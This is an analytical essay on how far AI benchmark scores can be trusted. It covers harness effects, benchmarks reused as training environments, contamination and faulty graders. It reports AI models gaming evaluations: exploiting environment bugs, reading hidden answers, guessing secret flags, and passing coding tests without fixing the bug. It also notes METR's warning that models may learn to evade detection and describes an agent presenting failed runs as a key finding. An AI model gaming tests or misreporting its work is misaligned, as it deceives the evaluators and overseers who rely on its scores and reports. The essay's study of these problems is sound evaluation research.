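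In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of discarding it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as much text.

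Schema, a harness that outside researchers built, scored far higher with the same model. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% for a pair of Claude models. Selection contributed to these scores, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

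Later models did better with either kind of harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, unpublished games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The middle row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The bottom row gives ARC Prize's figures as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% required a special set-up.

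On the unpublished games with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, so the models clearly improved between July and September. But comparing that score with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% also credits the model with gains that came from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the higher figure when it announced the model.

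GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning effort setting. Across six effort levels, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted one. The adapted runs were also cheaper.

OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize told The Decoder that a common set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, but it has since decided to publish scores with and without those settings. Safety evaluators should usually care more about the score with the company's settings, since someone misusing a model has no reason to delete its memory after every move.

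A high score from a harness like Schema, which its designers built around these games, is harder to interpret. It is important evidence of what existing models can do if the same method helps agents with other unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence if the method works only on coloured grids.

High scores tend to come from many small changes. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on a free, downloadable model that scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with a single graphics card and no internet access. Its agents save confirmed rules and failed guesses in files to consult later. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware, sped up its output, and gave it further training for one entry. Frieder credits the combination of these techniques rather than any single one. A developer working this way needs a benchmark cheap enough to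 run after every change.

### Turning a test into training

A developer could turn the accounts task from the first section into training material with very little work, because a benchmark with automatic grading already includes the environment, tasks and grader used for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the simulated workplace where the model makes these attempts, and companies usually buy it together with tasks and graders.

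The developer would copy the shared folder and the company chat, including the simulated Dana, and let the agent attempt the task perhaps 64 times. In most attempts, the agent would guess the hotel bill. In a few, it would ask Dana for the receipt, and the grading program would give those attempts more points. The training program would compare the attempts and make asking more likely. After enough tasks like this, the agent would probably ask for missing receipts at other invented firms too, and perhaps at real ones.

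If all 64 attempts get the same score, the training program can't use the comparison to improve the model. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they want a model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time before they train it on that task. Once it passes about 70% of the time, they might move on to harder tasks.

AI companies buy such environments in large numbers, and some closely resemble automation benchmarks. Barber and Denain include filing an expense report among the office tasks for which demand is growing fastest. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. It reported that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000. Single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive use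 costs four to five times as much.

In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Suppliers have continued to attract investment. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports $500 million a year for the six largest, but this covers data services in general, and nobody has published a separate estimate for environments.

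These prices make sense because computing is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer reuses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from persuading customers that buying cheap tasks wastes money in the long run. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a company could pay a professional $1,000 to design a realistic task and spend even more on computing.

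Brown (2025) points out in *RL Environments at Scale* that the same environment can be used for both training and testing. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Mercor, which makes APEX-Agents, also sells environments. Its customers can therefore buy practice material from a firm that knows what the test tasks are like, though this does not mean that they train on the test tasks themselves.

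Training on close copies of a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score with little improvement on other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, then tested them on ArenaHard, which closely tracks the Arena's rankings. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

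### Where validity and resistance to optimisation agree

Realistic benchmarks tend to be slow and expensive to run, which also makes them hard for developers to iterate against. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), benchmark builders want fast, automatic grading, so they choose tidy tasks with clear answers and leave out much of what people do at work. Companies also find it hard to improve their models' writing, partly because nobody can easily measure whether the latest version writes better.

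An Epoch AI researcher proposed a more subjective test and tried it on three tasks from their own job. Agents had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write a newsletter article, and publish an article on two platforms. The researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and found none of the results good enough to use. The website looked impressive but gave wrong figures, and one agent invented footnotes. No developer could run this test on a hundred versions of a model, but three tasks judged by one person are also a weak basis for general claims.

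Difficult grading gives a benchmark only limited protection against optimisation. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply even though people grade the work and nearly all the projects are private. Developers could have raised their scores by improving their models on similar work, without practising on the index itself.

Developers may not need the benchmark's human evaluators either. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge was lenient but still ranked the models roughly correctly, which is enough for an engineer choosing between two versions. An engineer who relies heavily on such a judge risks getting more work that it wrongly rates highly, such as attractive bathroom pictures that do not match the 3D model.

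Hidden tasks do not prevent optimisation either. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest to solve the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, counts 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The organisers report top scores only on puzzles that are not public, yet Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Contestants used public practice puzzles, automatic grading and many attempts to build systems that solve unseen puzzles.

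### Where they conflict

The partial credit that gives forecasters an early warning also helps developers. Suppose an agent completes the accounts task in one attempt out of 1,000. It has about a 6% chance of completing the task at least once in 64 attempts, so training on passes and failures alone usually wouldn't improve it. Suppose the grader also gives two points for getting Dana's receipt, and the agent gets it by asking in 3% of attempts. The chance that at least one of the 64 attempts earns those points is about 86%, and training can build on the attempts that do.

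Open Philanthropy wanted a range of difficulty for forecasting, and Barber and Denain's interviewees want the same in a training set because the model then always has something to learn next. A test-maker can keep part of the benefit for forecasters by scoring every checkpoint but giving developers only the total. Developers could still design their own checkpoints, though that takes work.

Precise scores help developers as well as forecasters. On 200 tasks, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of about five points if the errors are independent, so a real gain of two points is easy to miss. With 5,000 tasks, the standard error falls to one point and the gain will probably show. A benchmark of ten or twenty long tasks makes it very difficult for developers to tune a model by tracking such small gains, but its noisier scores are also less useful to forecasters and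 to anyone deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The conflict is sharpest for AI research, the ability the previous section gave the strongest reasons to monitor. AI companies want agents that can do this research, employ experts who can design the tasks, and can use the results immediately. Many research tasks are also easy to iterate on. For example, when the goal is to train a small neural network as fast as possible, developers can grade attempts with a clock and an accuracy check. Barber and Denain mention that one supplier offered bounties for environments including a similar race to train a small language model.

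Better construct validity does not help here, because a developer that raises its score on an excellent test of AI research has an agent that is better at AI research. A realistic test of theft is also highly relevant to a threat, but it is less likely to become a target because most companies have no commercial reason to train agents to steal money. Tests of cyberattack fall in between, because skill at finding weaknesses in software is valuable to defenders. None of this settles whether the harm from faster progress in AI capabilities outweighs the benefit of knowing about the danger.

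Evaluators have some choice about which AI research tasks to test. Speeding up a training script gives feedback in minutes, while it may take months to find out whether a research project was a good choice. Evaluators would learn more about full automation by testing that kind of judgement, and developers would have less to practise on. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script has a similar advantage, even though its task is easy to grade, because each participant has to work for eight hours. A company could repeat the pilot for every major release, but it would be a very slow way to compare a hundred versions of a model.

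## Gaming: scores that rise without the ability

A lucky score usually falls when testers run new tasks, but other inflated scores stay high no matter how many times testers repeat the test. These scores may be high because the model learned the answers in training or the agent found them online while working. The grader may also be faulty, or the agent may exploit a flaw in the test environment.

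All of this can happen even when the developer is honest. In *Background*, part of a late-2025 write-up on models that cheat, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counts a solution as cheating if the evaluator didn't intend it, even if the model broke no stated rule and didn't understand that it was doing anything wrong. Such solutions mean that the test may not be measuring what its makers think, and they put models that respect the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage.

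| Fault | How it could happen in the accounts task | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the task in training | Someone had posted the finished March spreadsheet online | Too high |
| The agent finds the answer during the test | A web search turns up the answer key | Too high |
| The grader is faulty | The program rejects a correct total in an unexpected cell, or accepts an empty file | Too low or too high |
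| The agent exploits the test environment | It opens a file where the test-maker stored the answer key | Too high if testers count this as a pass, perhaps too low if they count it as a failure |

### How testers find each fault

Language models are trained on web pages that may include a benchmark's tasks and solutions, a problem called contamination. To detect it, researchers give a model part of a task and ask for the rest, or for the official solution. A model that can reproduce either was almost certainly trained on it, but a model that can't may still have benefited from training on it. Comparing scores on old and new tasks helps only if both sets are equally hard. Every program was less accurate on the new ImageNet pictures, for example, probably because they were slightly harder.

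Answers found during the test are easier to detect, because testers can see which pages the agent opened. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web to answer medical questions. They looked for web addresses that host exam questions, compared each page's text with the question, and had a language model judge whether the page revealed the answer. On one set of Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right 19% of the time just before finding an answer and 79% just after.

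A leaked answer raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam, but web search raised its score only from 97% to 99%. The largest inflation Wang and colleagues found was about 4%.

Faulty graders are harder to find because testers have to check both failures and passes. Checking the tasks that a strong model failed will reveal graders that reject good work. To find graders that accept bad work, testers can read the answers that passed or run an agent that does nothing. One such agent passed 38% of the airline tasks.

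Testers read transcripts, the full records of what agents did, to catch agents exploiting the environment. They can also set tasks that nobody could complete honestly. CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any pass required cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

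When CAISI reviewed its own test records in 2025, it found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 coding tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, which added about one percentage point to its score. Attempts to cheat were much more common. In a set of hacking challenges, every model tried at least once to guess the secret text that proves success, but no guess was right.

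### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, had both contamination and faulty grading. Each task is to fix a fault that users reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the repair. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, to check whether the fault is gone and nothing else has broken.

Some of these tests failed correct fixes, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It published those 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, whose scores became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions.

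Then progress slowed. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults:

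- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the instructions had not mentioned, such as a function with one particular name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem came from a repair that had fixed three faults, but its description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes 82 faulty problems. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score:

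(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

The best score was already within three points of 84%. An agent can still pass a faulty problem by guessing or remembering the unstated requirement, so a score well above 84% might reflect memory more than skill.

There was good evidence that models remembered some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned the software release that introduced an option the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem in some cases. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

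On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it is not a neutral judge, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent test results, also labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%.

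OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests accept incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the most common issue in 9.4% of the tasks.

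### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating made little difference to the scores in CAISI's records, but in June 2026 it left METR without a usable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment and sometimes obtained information that the testers had meant to hide.

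METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This time it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Horizons currently double every 3.6 months, so that gap equals more than 16 months of progress.

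Each rule has a serious weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, when it may have taken an easier route. Counting it as success gives the model credit for the wrong skill. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

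The choice of rule also affects how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other estimates would make it look far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. But it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which weakens the case for calling it an independent measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the published report. METR said this had not changed any of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information.

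METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents itself. It warned that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the detection methods are reliable.

### Hindsight and a blocklist

Some GDPval tasks, such as the energy-market analysis, cover periods that are now past, which gives newer agents hindsight that the experts they compete against didn't have. These tasks are roughly 5% of the total, which would be about 11 of the 220 public tasks.

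Even so, hindsight cannot explain much of a high score. If a model already wins or ties 74% of comparisons, it probably loses only about three of those 11, and winning all three would add about 1.4 points. Test-makers could remove the advantage by hiding everything published after the task was written, though that is hard on the live web. Brand and Burnham also found two public tasks with links that no longer worked properly, which could lower scores instead.

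With the Remote Labor Index, the risk is instead that an agent finds a picture of the finished product online and copies it. The project descriptions don't turn up in a search, and Mazeika and colleagues say that nobody can download the complete solutions, but the team collected 33 projects from people who had already put their work online. The team therefore keeps a blocklist of websites that agents may not visit during the test.

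A blocklist covers only the sites its makers know about, and Brand and Burnham point out that an archive or another site may hold a copy. But even if an agent passed all 33 projects by copying and would otherwise have failed every one, copying from these sources would explain only about 14 percentage points of a 41% score.

### What each defence costs

The most direct protection against contamination is to keep tasks private. The three main benchmarks of paid work do this to very different degrees:

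| Benchmark | Public tasks | Private tasks | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 1,100 | 17% |
| Remote Labor Index | 10 | 230 | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 0 | 100% |

The Remote Labor Index bases its scores on the private projects. This should keep the scores comparable for longer, but outsiders can't repeat the test or search it for faults. They can inspect only the ten examples and the software that evaluators use.

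GDPval gets less protection from its private tasks than the table suggests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) based its headline results on 220 tasks that OpenAI then published, so models released later could have trained on them. The other 1,100 are hidden from the public but not from OpenAI, which also builds models. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that extra training improved an experimental GPT-5's performance on GDPval. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained it on the test tasks, but outsiders can't check. Even an independent test-maker usually has to send its private tasks to a company's computers to test that company's model.

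Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) released all of *APEX-Agents*, including the grading criteria and model answers, so other researchers can run the whole test. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) did so with a fixed June version of the software, because a later version relied on paid financial data. It found that agents did better when they could type commands than when they had only the office tools. But developers can also train on the published answers, which makes it harder to tell how much of the rise in the top score, from 24% at launch to 75.5% in September, reflects greater ability. Blocking web access during the test doesn't help if the model has already learned the answers.

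Writing new tasks after a model's training has ended solves that problem for a while. Test-makers can publish each old set when they replace it, so outsiders can eventually check the work. The main drawback is that scores become harder to compare over time, since a new set is unlikely to be exactly as hard as the old one. When METR enlarged its task set, for example, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon jumped even though the model had not changed. Testers can correct for this by running older models on the new tasks, as long as developers still offer those models.

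Restricting what agents can access during a test usually makes results easier to reproduce, because changes to the web no longer affect them. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it is moving its coding tests fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests will allow software installation and access to a few approved sites. Epoch AI also deletes the later history of each SWE-bench project, which contains the human-written fix. But these restrictions make the work less realistic, and GDPval couldn't be run fully offline because over half of its tasks need research.

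Wang and colleagues suggest letting all agents search the same closed collection of documents. That would make comparisons fairer, but the collection could still contain the answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to use selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to 100 medical exam questions, but the leakage rate was 78% on questions drawn from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues also want hosts of public benchmarks to make people register before downloading them, which would slow automated copying but slightly inconvenience outside researchers.

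Any change to the test conditions can also make new scores incomparable with past ones. Epoch AI rebuilt its SWE-bench set-up in February 2026, and models' scores improved significantly. It retested key models, and its main chart now leaves out results from before the change.

Transcript review can catch cheating that gets past all of these barriers, but it takes a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its tests, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. It also found refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Language models can do the first reading. CAISI's AI reviewers flagged too much at first, and people checked the flags. CAISI got more reliable results from the reviewers after it told them the intended solution. Wang and colleagues' automatic detector missed about one in six leaked answers on the benchmark where they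 could measure this.

Reviewers may disagree about what counts as cheating, so the same attempts can produce different scores. If reviewers get better at spotting cheating over time, they will disqualify newer models' attempts for cheating they missed in older models, and progress will look slower than it is. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes joint guidance with the UK institute and a free review tool, which may make testers' methods more consistent.

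Publishing the transcripts lets others check the reviewers' work. When users discovered that agents could find later versions of the code in SWE-bench Verified, they checked published records to see which results this had affected. But a transcript also reveals the task. CAISI suggests that testers could share transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private.

Human graders can accept good work that a program would reject, and an agent cannot edit their judgment as it might edit a grading file. But human graders are slow. For GDPval, three experts judged each of three attempts at 220 tasks. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which at over an hour each is about a year of full-time work. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a different panel might give a different score. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, but Patwardhan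 and colleagues still recommend experts. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

Human grading may also become harder to check as AI improves. Mazeika and colleagues personally reviewed every deliverable that their evaluators had passed, which was manageable when the best agent passed six projects. At a 41% pass rate, they would have to review about a hundred for one agent. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used programs to grade the 100 office tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, and published the tasks, the grading code and the human working times. Anyone can reproduce their scores, but developers can also train against the exact grader.

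Retiring a benchmark that is beyond repair stops new scores from misleading people, but it also ends a series that forecasters may have followed for years. The older results can still be useful. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal after its release, when models were much further from the limit set by its faulty tests. To connect an old series to a new one, researchers need to run the same models on both benchmarks before the old one stops being informative. That would not have been enough for SWE-bench Verified, because the recommended replacement also had serious faults.

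## Forecasting value: whether scores predict what AI does in real work

Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to what AI will do at work even when no answers have leaked, the graders work and no agents cheat. A benchmark's forecasting value also depends on what someone wants to predict.

Suppose successive agents score 30%, 45% and 60% on a set of invented bookkeeping tasks. An analyst who sees these scores could make three predictions:

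- The next agent will score about 75% on the same tasks.
- It will be able to do the March expenses at a real firm it has never seen.
- Firms will employ fewer accounts clerks in two years.

The 75% forecast will be about right if the trend continues. For it to predict success at a real firm, the invented tasks must also resemble real ones, which have missing receipts and unwritten rules. Clerks will lose their jobs only if firms also buy the agent, reorganise the work around it and don't give the clerks other work.

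### Agreeing about scores, disagreeing about catastrophe

In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy cited, participants who were worried about AI risk and those who were sceptical of it expected much the same benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) about both AI progress and disasters. Their predictions of disaster differed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

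When both sides expect the same score, seeing it cannot tell anyone which side is right. Suppose the worried and the sceptical both give a 60% chance that a model will pass some exam by a certain date. If it passes, neither view has gained any support. Now suppose they also predict whether an agent will run a small firm unaided for a year, and the worried side says 60% while the sceptics say 20%. If an agent does it, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now lean towards the worried one:

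0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

A forecaster who wants to learn about risk should therefore look for tests on which the two sides expect different results, even if the scores are noisier. Open Philanthropy was interested in consequential tasks largely for this reason. This approach won't always work, because some sceptics expect very capable AI but think people will keep it under control, and no capability benchmark can settle whether they are right.

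### GDPval as a leading indicator

Hundreds of experts worked on GDPval's tasks, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought the benchmark was the best candidate for a leading indicator of job automation, but argued in February 2026 that it had failed. GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals soon after the benchmark's release, yet AI's economic effects were still muted.

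February was early to give up on scores as a leading indicator, because GPT-5.2 was only about two months old and a leading indicator should move before the economy does. But the gap between scores and economic impact had not closed by October, when *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still described AI's economic impact as growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which AI beats people.

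One explanation is poor construct validity. Ho's complaint that automatic grading favours tidy tasks applies less to GDPval than to many other benchmarks, because human experts grade its main results. GDPval's tasks are tidy mostly because the agent receives clear instructions and the right files. An agent that can write an excellent report under those conditions might still be unable to use a vague request and a messy shared drive to work out which report somebody needs.

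Firms may also be slow to use what AI can already do, though some have moved very quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's staff use agents, says that the median researcher used them only modestly in January but was spending over $600 a day on them by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. By then, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour, having overtaken people only around June. OpenAI builds the agents, pays less for them than its customers do and employs people who enjoy using them. An insurance office has to check its contracts, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so the same change could easily take years.

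The remaining explanation is training to the test. Hong and colleagues compare some AI models to a high-school student whose teachers drill for the SAT. OpenAI has shown that extra training can raise a model's GDPval score, but nobody outside the company knows how closely the training resembled the test. Researchers could check by giving the same models new GDPval-style tasks that are just as tidy. A large fall in scores would point to training to the test. If scores held up while the models still failed in real offices, the problem would be the tasks themselves.

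The three explanations apply to different predictions. Slow adoption can explain why capable agents have had little effect on employment, but not why an agent fails at real work that an employer willingly gives it. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from an employer that knows a lot about AI and would like to use more of it.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate itself

None of the three tasks Ho gave to agents in February produced anything he wanted to use. He also forecast when agents would do each one well enough, and the forecasts are more useful now than the failures:

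| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two platforms | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the website, Ho could extrapolate from METR's time horizon. He guessed that someone who knew the economic model would need several days for the job, and he expected the horizon to reach about one day by the end of the year. By November, Faisal reports, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, roughly five times what Ho had expected, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Going by the horizon alone, AI should now be able to do the job.

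Ho had no such trend for writing and relied on his own impressions. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article, which fixed some problems but created others, and he thought it would be quicker to start again. He expects slower progress in writing partly because companies have less to gain from it. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives a very rough estimate that total wages are nine times as large in software engineering.

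Publishing the article, which takes Ho about two hours, was the dullest of the three tasks and gave the agents the most trouble. Claude could not copy the whole text out of Google Docs, so it read the text one screenshot at a time. At one point, another agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. A firm would want a success rate much higher than 50% before letting an agent publish unsupervised.

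Epoch ran a larger trial in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt per task and no help from people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, meeting on average 65% of the rubric items Epoch would use to judge an employee's work.

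No model could reliably meet Epoch's standards in the trial, which included building data tools, the area closest to Ho's website. So although the time horizon quickly passed Ho's forecast, his much more pessimistic forecast about real work still looks reasonable.

### Why 65% is not 65% of the way

Epoch considers a task ready to hand over to an AI agent when the agent scores 100% on it. According to Hong and colleagues, every output that scored around 65% would have needed revision or deserved rejection if a person had submitted it. An agent could get the same average by doing 65% of the tasks perfectly and failing completely at the rest. Epoch could then hand over most of the work, but with the agents it tested, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in every piece.

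The missing items may also be the hardest. In research design, the models came up with promising directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that could have clear writing, correct arithmetic and a good chart, and earn most of the points on a rubric, but it would still mislead readers who believed it.

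We also can't predict from past gains how long the remaining items will take. If the leading score had risen from 55% to 65% in three months, a straight line would reach 100% ten and a half months later. That assumes AI will master the remaining items as quickly as the earlier ones, and we have no particular reason to expect that learning to doubt a surprising result takes as long as learning to format a chart.

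In one respect, the score understates how close automation is. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers replace every task that AI masters with a harder one, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the organisation's work. A forecaster would want to know how many tasks Epoch has handed over to AI, as well as the score on the rest.

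The chart is also evidence about adoption, since Epoch started using AI for a task once the quality was good enough. That supports Hong and colleagues' expectation of much larger economic effects as AI becomes good enough at more tasks. But most employers are less keen on AI than Epoch is, and may not notice when it has become good enough at a task.

In November, Hong tried again with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from Fable 5.1's 166, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 may still have done considerably better work than Fable 5.1, since a pass-or-fail standard doesn't measure improvement that falls short of a pass.

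These are small trials at an unusual workplace. The people who set the standard were judging whether AI could do their own jobs, and might have been harder on it than an outside client would be. The agents also had to work without feedback, which few new employees do. But Epoch had no model to sell and good reason to want the help.

### Work without a checkable answer

Epoch's agents did best at coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that required judgement. METR has found a similar pattern. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several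 weeks.

When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons in November, they also tested models on work in which judgement matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar exercise in September to test Claude Opus 5.5, using the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset.

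Designing evaluations is a good choice of task because it is part of METR's own research, and a model that could do it well would be helping to automate AI research, the ability METR is most concerned about. How poorly the result reflects on AI depends on how METR's staff would have scored human proposals. If they found only one in ten of those useful, they would reject ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so rejecting ten AI proposals in a row would be weak evidence that AI does worse than people. The evidence would be much stronger if they usually found human proposals useful.

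Models are also improving at evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that METR placed Opus 5.5 and other newer models "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts may differ because the bar for a borderline pass is lower than the bar for a useful design. Either way, moving from clearly below the bar to borderline in one year is faster progress than "not one was useful" might suggest.

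Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A forecaster can fit a line to hours or percentages, but it is much harder to extrapolate from a few judgments by researchers whose standards may change. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, is critical of much AI testing but welcomed the more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

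### From passing tests to useful software

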